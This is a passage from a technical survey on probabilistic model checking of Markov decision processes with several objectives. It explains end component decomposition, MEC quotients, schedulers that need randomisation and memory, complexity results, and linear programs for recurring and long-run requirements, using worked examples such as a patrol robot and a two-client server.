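Let n be the number of states and m the number of arrows. Tarjan's algorithm finds all strongly connected components in time proportional to n + m. Hartmanns and colleagues remove a component as soon as no arrow leaves it, which reduces later work. Every non-empty finite graph has such a component, so each round removes at least one state and there are at most n rounds. If every state has at least one outgoing arrow at the start, then n ≤ m and the total time is at most proportional to n · m.

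*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) lowered this bound to n², an improvement whenever the graph has many more arrows than states. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) reports that the best bound known at the time was the smaller of n² and m^1.5, and that no linear-time algorithm was known.

The largest speedup came from updating the strongly connected components as arrows are deleted, instead of recomputing them each time. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*, do this with a data structure whose updates take expected time proportional to m · log⁴ n in total. Their algorithm removes each component that no arrow leaves, along with the actions that might lead into it and any states left with no other action. The remaining steps take linear time, so the whole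 decomposition takes expected time proportional to m, up to logarithmic factors.

The only random choices in that algorithm are those inside the data structure. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) provides a deterministic structure for the same task, with total time

m · e^O((log m)^(5/6) · log log m).

The second factor grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of m. With this structure, the 2019 algorithm computes the MEC decomposition deterministically in almost linear time.

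According to Hartmanns and colleagues, probabilistic model checkers had not adopted an asymptotically faster algorithm that combines the search for components with a lockstep search, probably because it is complicated to implement.

Much the same happened with symbolic algorithms, which handle models too large to list state by state by storing whole sets of states as compact decision diagrams. These algorithms are compared by the number of set operations they need, which is on the order of n² for the classical method. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) reduces this to about n^1.5 but stores more sets at once. However, *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) cites an evaluation in which the classical method ran faster than newer algorithms with better bounds, so the paper aims to remove wasted work from the classical method.

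The robot with the corridor shows the waste. The classical method first finds that the dock, the patrol point and the corridor are strongly connected, then breaks up that component by deleting *deliver* and *cross*. INTERLEAVE picks a state and finds everything reachable from it. If it picks *delivered*, it finds only *delivered* itself. No path leads back, so no end component can contain an action that enters *delivered* from outside, and the algorithm deletes *deliver* immediately. If it picks *crashed* next, it deletes *cross*, then the corridor, which has no action left, and then *detour*. When it computes the component of the dock, only the loop remains.

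INTERLEAVE has the same worst-case bound as the classical method. Bansal and Singh tested both on 368 benchmark models with a limit of four minutes each. INTERLEAVE solved 19 more models and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both could solve. For a verifier in use today, these gains are probably more useful than a better exponent in the worst-case bound.

### Merging the loop and adding "stay"

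Once the verifier has the MECs, it builds the MEC quotient, a smaller MDP in which each MEC is a single state. In the version that Baier and colleagues use, the merged state keeps only the actions that are not part of the MEC. Any probability of moving to a state of the MEC becomes a probability of moving to the merged state. The merged state also gets a new action, *stay*, which represents remaining in the MEC for ever and leads with probability 1 to a new final state.

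For the robot, the dock and the patrol point merge into a state *loop*, where the run now starts. The actions *go* and *back* disappear, and two actions remain:

| Action in *loop* | Leads to |
|---|---|
| *deliver* | *delivered* with probability 0.8, *crashed* with probability 0.2 |
| *stay* | *patrolling for ever* with probability 1 |

Strictly, *delivered* and *crashed* are MECs too, and each gets a *stay* action that leads to its own final state. Neither has any other action, so we can treat them as final states themselves.

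The quotient has no end components apart from its final states. If it had another, replacing each merged state in it by the original MEC would give a closed and connected set of state-action pairs in the original model. This set would be an end component, so it would lie inside a single MEC. But it would also contain an action that the quotient kept, and the quotient keeps only actions that belong to no MEC.

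Under every scheduler, the quotient therefore reaches a final state with probability 1 and all expected visit counts are finite, so the strict balance equations are now correct. The flow can still represent an endless patrol, but only through *stay*, which exists only where the robot can patrol forever.

The safety constraint turns into a reachability constraint. The robot never crashes exactly when the run in the quotient ends in *delivered* or in *patrolling for ever*, so the designer's demands become

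- reach *delivered* with probability at least 0.4;
- reach *delivered* or *patrolling for ever* with probability at least 0.9.

Both are lower bounds on reaching absorbing targets, the kind of demand for which the visit-count program works.

In the robot's model, *crashed* is absorbing, so the state always shows whether a crash has happened. Other safety constraints need an extra step first. Suppose the robot could also drive from the dock into a street and back, and the designer limited the probability of its ever entering the street. The dock, the patrol point and the street would form one MEC, whose single *stay* action would cover both runs that avoid the street and runs that enter it. Baier and colleagues therefore build a product MDP, whose states also record which of the relevant sets the run has visited. The record of whether the robot has entered the street can change from no to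 yes but never back, so no end component contains both values. The loop splits into two MECs, one without the street and one with it, and only the final state of the MEC without the street counts towards the constraint. With k sets to record, the product can have up to 2ᵏ copies of each state.

Recent papers adapt the *stay* action to other questions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses four shared final states to distinguish the possible combinations of two recurrence goals. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), a merged state can have several *stay* actions, one for each combination of target sets. A requirement to visit sets infinitely often then becomes a requirement to reach certain states. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) attaches a cost to staying in each MEC. A shortest-path calculation on the quotient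 then gives the lowest long-run average cost at which a disturbance can make a strategy fail.

### Solving for the robot

The linear program for the quotient needs only two variables, the count d of *deliver* and the count s of *stay*. Nothing leads back to *loop*, so the whole program is

d + s = 1,

0.8d ≥ 0.4,

0.8d + s ≥ 0.9.

The delivery demand gives d ≥ 0.5. Substituting s = 1 − d into the safety demand gives 1 − 0.2d ≥ 0.9, so d ≤ 0.5. The only solution is d = s = ½. The robot then delivers with probability exactly 0.4 and avoids a crash with probability 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

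Neither demand can be raised without lowering the other. A delivery attempt succeeds four times as often as it crashes, so under every scheduler the crash probability is a quarter of the delivery probability. If the designer raised the delivery demand to 0.41, the probability of never crashing could be at most 1 − 0.41/4 = 0.8975. The Pareto curve is the straight line from (0, 1), for a robot that only patrols, to (0.8, 0.8), for one that always attempts a delivery.

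Without *back*, the dock and the patrol point belong to no end component. The verifier merges nothing and adds no *stay* action there, so all flow must pass through *deliver*. The crash probability is then 0.2, and the program correctly has no solution.

A small fault in the loop has nearly the same effect as deleting *back*. If *back* causes a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns the robot to the dock, the loop is no longer an end component, as with the faulty transmitter, and *stay* disappears. The balance equations give d + 0.01b = 1, and the crash probability is 0.2d + 0.01b = 1 − 0.8d, which is at least 0.2. The highest probability of never crashing therefore drops from 1 to 0.8, and it would drop just as far if the fault had probability one in a billion. This is correct for a demand about all future time, because any constant risk per lap eventually leads to a crash if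 the robot keeps circling. If the robot works eight-hour shifts, the designer should include the end of the shift in the model, or the verifier will reject controllers that are good enough in practice.

The answer can thus depend on whether a probability is exactly zero, which an engineer who estimates it from data may not know. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) extends MEC decomposition to Markov chains in which each state has a set of possible transition distributions. A single transition graph is no longer enough, so the algorithm solves linear programs to determine which moves the sets permit. For n states it needs on the order of n³ linear programs, and the total time is still polynomial.

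### Remembering the coin

In the quotient, the solution is a memoryless scheduler that chooses *deliver* or *stay* with probability ½ each. It makes this choice once per run, so we can't copy it to the original model by choosing *deliver* or *back* with probability ½ each at the patrol point. The robot would choose again at every visit, and the probability that it had not yet attempted a delivery after ten visits would be 0.5¹⁰, or less than 0.001.

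No other fixed probability works either. If the robot attempts a delivery with probability q > 0 at each visit, it is certain to make an attempt eventually, so it delivers with probability 0.8 and avoids a crash with probability 0.8. If q = 0, it delivers with probability 0 and avoids a crash with probability 1. Memoryless schedulers therefore produce only the vectors (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1), neither of which meets both demands.

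Memory without randomisation does not help. Nothing random happens before the first delivery attempt, so a deterministic scheduler always has the same history as input up to that point. It either attempts a delivery at a fixed visit or never does, so it can achieve only the same two vectors.

The scheduler that tosses a coin before the run meets both demands because it remembers the result, which takes one bit of memory. A scheduler could also do without the initial coin toss and let the chance of trying to deliver shrink over time. Suppose that, if it has not yet tried, it tries to deliver at the k-th visit with probability 1/(k + 1)². The probability of no attempt in the first k visits is then (k + 2)/(2k + 2), which tends to ½. This also meets both demands, but the scheduler needs unbounded memory to count its visits.

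These results are consistent with the theorem that memoryless schedulers suffice for absorbing targets. The theorem applies to the quotient, where *patrolling for ever* is an absorbing state, but the original model has no such state. In any model, as Baier and colleagues note, a memoryless scheduler either leaves a MEC with probability 1 or stays in it with probability 1. So whenever a solution of the quotient divides its flow between *stay* and the other actions of a merged state, the scheduler for the original model needs memory.

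Baier and colleagues use only two memory locations, one for staying and one for leaving. When a run enters a MEC, the scheduler picks one of the two at random, with the probabilities from the quotient. If it picks staying, it uses only internal actions from then on. The robot starts inside its MEC, so it makes this choice at the start of the run. It leaves by choosing *deliver* at the patrol point. If a MEC has several exits, the scheduler must also use each exit with the right probability.

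## A loop with two exits: building the scheduler and counting its memory

Baier and colleagues use a two-state loop to show how a scheduler can take several exits with the right probabilities. The states are *first* and *second*, and runs enter at *first*. Each state has one internal action, which always leads to the other state, and one action that leaves the loop.

The quotient merges the whole loop into one state. In that state, the solution assigns probability 1/4 to *stay*, 1/4 to the exit at *first* and 1/2 to the exit at *second*. A run that leaves must therefore do so at *first* with probability 1/3 and at *second* with probability 2/3.

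Copying these numbers into the original model does not work. Suppose the scheduler takes the exit at *first* with probability 1/3 on each visit, and the exit at *second* with probability 2/3. The run then leaves from *first* with probability 3/7 and from *second* with probability 4/7, because it always reaches *first* before *second* and repeats the loop if it takes neither exit.

### Exit chances for each visit

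Baier and colleagues use exit chances of 1/6 at *first* and 2/5 at *second*. To check them, let v₁ and v₂ be the expected numbers of visits to the two states. The run visits *first* once on entry and again whenever it continues from *second*, so

v₁ = 1 + (3/5)v₂, v₂ = (5/6)v₁.

The solution is v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 5/3. The run leaves from *first* with probability 2 · 1/6 = 1/3 and from *second* with probability 5/3 · 2/5 = 2/3, as required.

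Baier and colleagues prove that suitable exit chances exist for any finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other, any distribution δ for the state where runs enter, and any distribution μ for the state where they should leave. Each state s can be given an exit chance λ(s) between 0 and 1 such that the run leaves from s with probability exactly μ(s).

Linear equations for the expected visits give these chances. Let c(s) be the expected number of visits to s after which the run continues inside the loop. Every other visit ends with an exit, so the total number of visits is c(s) + μ(s), and it must satisfy

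c(s) + μ(s) = δ(s) + Σᵤ c(u) · P(u, s).

Since μ is given, the only unknowns are the values c(s). The exit chance is then

λ(s) = μ(s) / (c(s) + μ(s)).

The equations have a solution because δ and μ both sum to 1. Adding a multiple of the chain's stationary distribution (the long-run share of time spent in each state) to any solution gives another. A large enough multiple makes every c(s) positive, which puts every exit chance between 0 and 1.

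In the example the equations reduce to c₁ = c₂ + 2/3, where c₂ is the expected number of returns from *second* to *first*. Setting c₂ = 1 gives a probability of leaving on each visit of 1/6 at *first* and 2/5 at *second*. Setting c₂ = 0 gives 1/3 and 1, so the run leaves from *first* with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves from *second* straight away. Both schedulers meet the same constraints, but the one with c₂ = 0 spends less time in the loop.

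A larger MEC may have several internal actions or several exits in one state. Baier and colleagues' scheduler picks uniformly among the internal actions and divides the exit chance among the exits in proportion to their visit counts in the quotient.

### One coin for each entry

The complete scheduler combines these exit chances with a coin toss whose result it remembers, as in the patrol robot example. Here the coin gives "stay" with probability 1/4 and "leave" with probability 3/4. After "leave", the exit chances ensure that the run leaves the MEC with probability 1. Outside the MECs, the scheduler copies the quotient's scheduler. If the run later enters another MEC, or the same one again, the scheduler tosses a new coin with the odds for that MEC. The scheduler needs the result only until the run leaves the MEC, so two memory locations are enough however many MECs the model has.

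This coin changes the scheduler's memory rather than its next action, so it is a stochastic memory update. Baier and colleagues take the idea from *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011), which also shows how to convert its two-location schedulers into finite-memory schedulers with deterministic updates. For the loop with two exits, one can do this by randomizing the actions instead of the memory updates. On the first lap, the scheduler takes the exit at *first* with probability 1/4 and, if it is still inside, the exit at *second* with probability 2/3. If the run returns to *first*, the memory always switches to "stay". Overall, the run leaves at *first* with probability 1/4, leaves at *second* with probability 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2, and stays in the loop with probability 1/4.

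A finite-memory scheduler can randomise its initial memory location, its actions or its memory updates. With unlimited memory, randomising the actions is as powerful as drawing a deterministic scheduler at random before the run. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that this equivalence fails for finite memory. A scheduler that tosses a coin at every step can produce infinitely many action sequences, whereas a finite-memory scheduler that randomises only at the start draws from finitely many deterministic schedulers. The most powerful class needs random updates together with either random actions or a random initial location.

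That comparison requires the same distribution over whole runs, which is more than a designer with a list of probability constraints needs. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves that one random draw before the run is enough for such constraints. With k constraints, a scheduler can match any achievable vector of probabilities by drawing one of at most k + 1 deterministic schedulers and following it throughout. The result also covers expected rewards, provided that they are finite under every scheduler. The proof first shows that every expected vector is a weighted average of vectors that deterministic schedulers produce. By Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 of these vectors suffice in k dimensions.

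In one example, a commuter can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike. No deterministic scheduler both gets the commuter to work on time with probability above 0.9 and keeps the average journey below 27 time units. Choosing at random between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" meets both constraints. Randomness is useful here only for balancing the two aims.

### Targets that do not end the run

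A scheduler may also need memory when a run can visit one target and then another. Suppose a rover at its base can choose *visit A*, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or *visit B*, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The rover returns to the base after a success and is stuck forever after a failure. The designer wants the rover to visit A with probability at least 0.81 and B with probability at least 0.76.

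If the rover goes to A first and then to B, it visits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. In the opposite order, the probabilities are 0.72 for A and 0.8 for B. Tossing a fair coin to choose the order gives exactly 0.81 for A and 0.76 for B.

A memoryless scheduler cannot do this, because it may send the rover back to a place it has already visited and risk another failure. If the scheduler picks each action with probability 1/2, the rover visits A with probability 0.75 and B with probability about 0.73. To raise the probability of visiting A to 0.81, the scheduler must pick *visit A* with probability at least 9/14 every time, which limits the probability of visiting B to at most about 0.68.

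The product MDP adds the missing record of visited targets to each state. For the rover, the record is ∅, {A}, {B} or {A, B}, so the base becomes four states. A successful visit to A changes the record from ∅ to {A}, or from {B} to {A, B}. At the base, a memoryless scheduler for the product can toss a coin when the record is ∅, choose *visit B* when it is {A}, and choose *visit A* when it is {B}.

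The rover eventually gets stuck with probability 1. The stuck state also has four copies, and "visit A" now means "end in a copy whose record contains A". This makes the demand a lower bound on the probability of reaching certain absorbing states, so the visit-count program can decide whether a scheduler can meet it. To run the resulting scheduler on the original model, a controller keeps the record as part of its memory and updates it as the rover moves.

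The number of records can double with each additional target set. Ten sets can multiply the number of states by 1,024, and twenty by more than a million. A verifier needs to build only the combinations that some run can reach, which are often far fewer.

### Memory that no construction can avoid

In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) use a simple family of models to prove that no construction can always avoid this growth. A percentile query sets a minimum probability for meeting each of its thresholds, such as arriving within a given time in at least 95% of runs and keeping fuel use below a limit in at least half of them. Reaching several targets is the basic case.

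In their models, a run first passes through k random junctions, each of which sends it left or right with probability 1/2, and then through k controlled junctions, where the scheduler chooses the direction. For each i, one target contains the left branches of the i-th random and i-th controlled junctions, and another contains their right branches. To visit all 2k targets with probability 1, the scheduler must always choose the opposite of the corresponding random result, so it has to remember k results.

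A scheduler with fewer than 2ᵏ memory states must treat both results of some random junction alike. If it goes left with probability p at the matching controlled junction, it misses the left target with probability (1 − p)/2 and the right target with probability p/2. These cannot both be 0, so randomisation cannot replace the memory. For k = 10, the scheduler needs 1,024 memory states for a model with about 60 states.

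Randour and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether one scheduler can visit every target with probability 1. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. Researchers widely believe that these hardest problems need more than polynomial time.

The hardness proof translates logical formulas of the form "there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃ …" into MDPs. A run goes through the variables in order. The scheduler chooses the values of the "there is" variables, and fair coin flips determine the rest. For each condition in the formula, the states that make it true form a target set. The formula is true exactly when some scheduler visits all the target sets with probability 1.

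For the upper bound, the algorithm recursively checks at each target state whether the remaining targets can be reached from there with probability 1. It then checks whether the run can reach, with probability 1, a state that passed the first check. Each level of the recursion removes at least one target, so the depth is at most the number of targets and the algorithm can reuse its memory.

These results concern the length of the query. For a fixed number of targets, the product is only a constant factor larger than the model, and the running time is polynomial. Randour and colleagues point out that queries in applications are typically small, while models can be very large.

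The growth is also much slower when the targets are nested, so that each set contains the next. Suppose a drone should climb above 100 metres with probability 0.9 and above 200 metres with probability 0.5. A run that has climbed above 200 metres has also climbed above 100, so there are only three possible records. For q nested sets, Randour and colleagues use q + 1 copies of the model and decide the query in polynomial time.

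The scheduler then needs memory proportional to q, and some models require that much. In one such model with three targets, actions a₃, a₂ and a₁ succeed with probabilities 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and after a failure no further target can be reached. The constraints are to reach t₃, t₂ or t₁ with probability 3/4, to reach t₂ or t₁ with probability 1/2, and to reach t₁ with probability 1/4. Only a scheduler that plays a₃, a₂ and a₁ in that order meets all three, and it has to remember which actions it has already played.

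### Schedulers without coins

Engineers often have reasons to rule out randomisation or limit memory. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, note that random choices make runs harder to reproduce and therefore to debug. Physicians may not want a treatment plan that depends on chance, and a manufacturer wants all copies of a product to have the same design. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Small devices may lack room for a large memory.

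These restrictions can make demands unachievable. In the three-action model, for example, meeting the demand (0.4, 0.56) requires mixing actions. Memory can matter as much. In an example by Delgrange and colleagues, a deterministic memoryless scheduler can reach both of two targets with probability 0.7, while a deterministic scheduler that acts differently on its first visit to one state reaches them with probabilities 1 and 0.8.

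A scheduler can sometimes use memory instead of random choices. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, each step before the scheduler switches actions halves the chance of reaching the first target, so switching after k steps reaches the two targets with probabilities 0.5ᵏ and 1 − 0.5ᵏ. A deterministic scheduler has to count the steps, so its memory grows with k. Memory is not always enough, since no deterministic scheduler can meet the patrol robot's requirements, however much memory it has.

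Finding a simple scheduler can also be harder than finding a general one. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless scheduler meets a list of constraints is NP-complete, even for two reachability constraints. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given total.

An MDP can encode the question of whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 sum to 12. The four numbers sum to 25, so the MDP begins with a random move to one of four states, with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. In each state, the scheduler chooses between two absorbing targets. The demands are 12/25 for the first target and 13/25 for the second. They sum to 1, so the scheduler must meet both exactly. A deterministic scheduler can do so only by choosing the first target in states whose numbers sum to 12, here 3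 and 9. A randomised scheduler doesn't need such a subset, because it can choose the first target with probability 12/25 in every state.

Trying all deterministic memoryless schedulers is hopeless, as the benchmarks of Delgrange and colleagues often have more than 10^10,000 of them. They use mixed-integer linear programming instead, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair gets a variable b(s, a), which is 1 if the scheduler picks the action and 0 otherwise, and the variables for each state sum to 1. When the targets are absorbing, they can combine these variables with the visit-count program by adding

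y(s, a) ≤ V(s) · b(s, a),

where V(s) is an upper bound on the expected visits to s. An action that the scheduler does not pick then has count 0.

For other targets, their program uses the probability x(s) of reaching the target from each state s, and end components again allow wrong solutions. If the chosen action in s leads back to s, the equation for that state is x(s) = x(s), which any number satisfies. The solver could then set x(s) to 1 even though the run never reaches the target.

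Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by marking the states where the chosen actions trap the run, and setting x(s) to 0 there. The program may mark a state only if it also marks every state the chosen action can lead to. To ensure that traps are marked, it sends one unit of extra flow into each relevant MEC, divided equally among the MEC's states. All of this flow must leave through an exit or at a marked state. If the chosen actions form a closed loop, the flow inside has no exit, so the program has to mark a state there. The marks serve much the same purpose as the *stay* actions in the quotient.

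The Pareto curve is also harder to find for deterministic memoryless schedulers. It is a set of separate points, and maximising weighted sums misses any point that lies below a line between two others. Delgrange and colleagues therefore divide the space of vectors into regions and solve a mixed-integer program for each region still undecided.

They implemented the method in the model checker Storm and tested it on 13 benchmarks with a two-hour limit. The number of states was a poor guide to running time. At the coarser of two precisions, a model of an unmanned aircraft with about 200,000 states took 400 seconds, while a scheduling model with 117 states took 2,042 seconds. A mutual-exclusion protocol with three objectives did not finish.

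A scheduler gains a little memory if we form the product of the model with K memory locations and let the scheduler choose the next location along with each action. A deterministic memoryless scheduler for this product is a deterministic scheduler with K memory locations for the original model. On a polling benchmark, two locations with a single permitted switch between them gave better trade-offs than a record of the visited targets. That record would be the best memory for schedulers that can randomise, but a deterministic scheduler can use the switch to imitate a random choice.

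The hardness applies to exact answers. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* proves that polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the best deterministic policy under constraints on expected costs, which settles a question that was open for nearly 25 years. Subset sum is similar, since finding an exact total is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best achievable total as the user asks. If an engineer's thresholds are estimates, a near-optimal deterministic scheduler may be good enough.

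## Two clients served for ever: recurring and long-run requirements

A server has two clients, and its designer wants every request from each to receive a response eventually. Etessami and colleagues use this example to motivate multi-objective queries, because serving one client more reliably may mean serving the other less reliably. Neither requirement is a reachability or safety constraint, because no finite part of a run settles whether it is met. The server may answer a million requests and never answer the next, and even a wait of a million steps doesn't show that a request will go unanswered.

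Even very weak demands of this sort can require a scheduler with both randomness and memory. Suppose the server can keep answering client 1 or move to client 2 for good, and the designer asks only that it serve each client for ever with positive probability. The server faces the same choice as in the small MDP with labels P₁ and P₂ that Etessami and colleagues describe, so it needs both. It can, for example, choose a client at random once and then keep to that choice.

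### From requirements to final states

The general method handles all ω-regular requirements, the ones that a finite automaton can check while reading an infinite run. For one client, the automaton needs only two states, *open* and *clear*. A request moves it to *open* and a response moves it back to *clear*. The server meets the requirement exactly when the automaton is in *clear* infinitely often.

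Other requirements also restrict where a run may settle. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (F, E) of sets of states. A run satisfies it if, for at least one pair, the run visits F infinitely often and from some point on stays in E. Deterministic automata with Rabin conditions can express every ω-regular requirement. In the version of Baier and colleagues, the method has five steps:

1. Translate each requirement into a deterministic automaton with a Rabin condition.
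2. Form the product of the MDP with all the automata.
3. For each MEC of the product and each set I of requirements, determine whether some end component inside the MEC satisfies all the requirements in I.
4. Build the MEC quotient. For each set I that passed the test, give the merged state an action "stay and satisfy I" that leads to a final state for I.
5. Solve a reachability query in which the final state for I counts towards every requirement in I.

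The method works because a Rabin condition depends only on the states that a run visits infinitely often. With probability 1 these states form an end component, which determines which requirements the run satisfies. Conversely, a scheduler that has chosen to satisfy I can go to a suitable end component and pick uniformly among its actions for ever.

For step 3, the verifier picks one pair (F, E) for each requirement in I and keeps only the states in every chosen E. It then computes the MECs of what remains and checks whether one of them contains a state from each chosen F. If no choice of pairs succeeds, no end component satisfies every requirement in I.

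A made-up version of the server shows how the final states work. At the start, the server can try to connect to both clients. This succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise neither client is connected. The server can also try to connect to a single client, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Connections last for ever, and a connected client sends a new request after each answer. The designer wants the server to answer all of client 1's requests with probability at least 0.7 and all of client 2's with probability at least 0.4.

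When both clients are connected, the server can answer them in turn, so this MEC leads to a final state for {1, 2}. A single connection leads to a final state for {1} or {2}. Suppose the server tries to connect to both clients with probability c and to client 1 alone with probability 1 − c. The demands become

0.6c + 0.9(1 − c) ≥ 0.7, 0.6c ≥ 0.4,

which give c = 2/3. The two demands can add up to 1.1 because the final state for {1, 2} counts towards both.

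### One component, two incompatible requirements

A single MEC may be able to satisfy either of two requirements but not both. Baier and colleagues give an example with states s₀ to s₄. From s₀ the run enters one of two MECs, {s₁, s₂} or {s₃, s₄}, and cannot leave it. The first requirement is to visit s₁ infinitely often or eventually stay in s₄. The second is to eventually stay within {s₂, s₃, s₄}. The first must hold with probability at least 0.25 and the second with probability at least 0.75.

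No end component satisfies both requirements. The first requirement has two Rabin pairs, ({s₁}, all states) and (all states, {s₄}), and the second has the single pair (all states, {s₂, s₃, s₄}). An end component that satisfied both through the first requirement's pair for s₁ would have to contain s₁ and lie within {s₂, s₃, s₄}, which is impossible. One that satisfied both through the pair for s₄ would have to consist of s₄ alone, but no action keeps the run there.

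Each requirement can be satisfied on its own in {s₁, s₂}. A scheduler can keep moving through both states, which satisfies the first, or settle in s₂, which satisfies the second. The merged state for {s₁, s₂} therefore gets two *stay* actions, one leading to a final state for {1} and the other to a final state for {2}. The MEC {s₃, s₄} satisfies only the second requirement.

Let p be the probability that the run enters {s₁, s₂}, and let q be the probability that the scheduler then chooses the first requirement. The first requirement holds with probability pq, and the second with probability

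p(1 − q) + (1 − p) = 1 − pq.

To meet the demands, pq must be exactly 0.25. A scheduler can achieve this whenever it can enter {s₁, s₂} with probability at least 0.25. If p is 0.5, for example, it tosses a fair coin on entry and remembers the result. A verifier that recorded only that this MEC "can satisfy 1" and "can satisfy 2" would count the same runs towards both. For p = 0.5, it would accept demands of 0.5 and 1, although the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

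Sometimes the scheduler has no such choice within a MEC. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* describes a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon for processes in a ring. At each step, a scheduler picks a process that holds a token, and the process passes the token to its left or right neighbour with probability 1/2 each. Tokens that meet merge. A single token eventually remains with probability 1 from every starting position and under every scheduler. With three processes, the three positions of this token form a MEC that contains no smaller end component, so every process holds the token infinitely often.

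Suppose process 3 is faulty and never passes a token on. The ring still ends up with a single token with probability 1, but process 3 keeps it for ever. Testing whether one token remains would not detect the fault, but comparing each process's probability of holding the token infinitely often would, because that probability is 1 for process 3 and 0 for the others. Such comparisons require each final state to record exactly which processes hold the token infinitely often. For lower bounds, it is enough to record the largest sets of requirements that an end component can satisfy together.

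### Where the method becomes expensive

For a fixed list of requirements, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. With k requirements, there are up to 2ᵏ sets to test for each MEC, and the numbers of Rabin pairs to choose from multiply. For example, five requirements with three pairs each allow 3⁵ = 243 choices.

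Baier and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some end component satisfies every Rabin condition in a list. A proposed end component is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one. The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

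Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

The corresponding MDP has a central state and one outer state for each variable. The scheduler can stay in the centre or move to any outer state, and each outer state leads back to the centre. An end component consists of the centre and any selection of outer states, which represent the true variables. Each bracket of the formula becomes a Rabin condition. The pair for "x₁" requires visiting x₁ infinitely often, and the pair for "not x₁" requires avoiding x₁ from some point on. The end component with outer states x₁ and x₃ satisfies all three conditions, so the formula is true when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false.

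The difficulty comes from choosing among the pairs. If every requirement has only one pair, there is only one choice to test, and the test takes polynomial time. The server's requirements are of this kind. Each is met if *clear* recurs, whichever other states are visited, so a scheduler loses nothing by moving through the whole MEC. One final state for each MEC is therefore enough.

Reachability and safety constraints avoid the difficulty for another reason. Their product MDP records which sets have been visited, and this record never shrinks, so it is the same in every state of a MEC. All end components in a MEC therefore satisfy the same constraints, and the verifier can determine which ones from any state in the MEC.

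Translating the requirements into automata can take even longer. Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step". For these formulas, the method of Etessami and colleagues takes time doubly exponential in the size of the query. A single formula already takes that long in the worst case, so allowing several does not raise the bound.

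Deterministic automata can grow large partly because they may have to record much of the recent past. Baier and colleagues consider another token ring, with seven processes, and the property that the ring eventually becomes stable and held seven tokens exactly k steps earlier. The ring could become stable at any step, so the automaton has to record which of the last k steps had seven tokens, which requires at least 2ᵏ states. For k = 12, the automaton in their experiments had 4,098.

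The problem is simpler when each requirement must hold either with probability 1 or with positive probability, because a verifier can then solve it from the graph of the product without a linear program. Etessami and colleagues first find the states from which a scheduler can satisfy all the probability-1 requirements by staying in a suitable component. They delete every state that has no path to one of these states, every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state left without an action, and repeat this until nothing changes. The requirements can all be met if, for each positive-probability requirement, the run can still reach a state from which a scheduler can satisfy it together with all the probability-1 requirements.

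### Long-run averages and two flows

A server can answer a client infinitely often but more and more rarely. A designer can rule this out by setting a bound on a long-run average. Each action earns a reward, such as 1 for answering client 1 and 0 otherwise, and the long-run average is the limit of the average reward per step.

When outcomes are random, such a bound can apply either to the expected average or to the probability that a run's average meets the bound. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a file server that gives a user 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and 20 kB/s with probability 0.8. The expected speed of 416 kB/s is useful to the operator, but a user who needs at least 1,500 kB/s cares more about the 0.2 probability of getting it.

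For expected averages, Brázdil and colleagues divide a run into a transient phase, in which the scheduler travels to a suitable MEC, and a recurrent phase, in which it stays there for ever. Their linear program has a flow for each phase. The variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times the scheduler uses action a in state s during the transient phase, and x(s, a) is the long-run frequency with which it uses that action in the recurrent phase. A third variable, w(s), is the probability of switching phases in s, which is possible only in states that belong to a MEC. All variables are at least 0, and they satisfy

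α(s) + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ y(u, b) · P(u, b, s) = Σₐ y(s, a) + w(s) for each state s,

Σₛ w(s) = 1,

Σₛ w(s) over the states of C = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ x(s, a) over the pairs of C, for each MEC C,

Σ₍ᵤ,ᵦ₎ x(u, b) · P(u, b, s) = Σₐ x(s, a) for each state s,

Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ x(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) ≥ vᵢ for each demand i.

The first equation balances the transient flow. A run that starts in s or enters it must either leave by an action or switch phases there. The second equation requires the run to switch phases with probability 1, which keeps the transient counts finite. The third makes the total frequency of actions in a MEC equal to the probability of switching phases in that MEC. The fourth balances the recurrent flow, so the scheduler enters each state as often as it leaves. The final inequality requires the expected average of reward rᵢ to be at least vᵢ.

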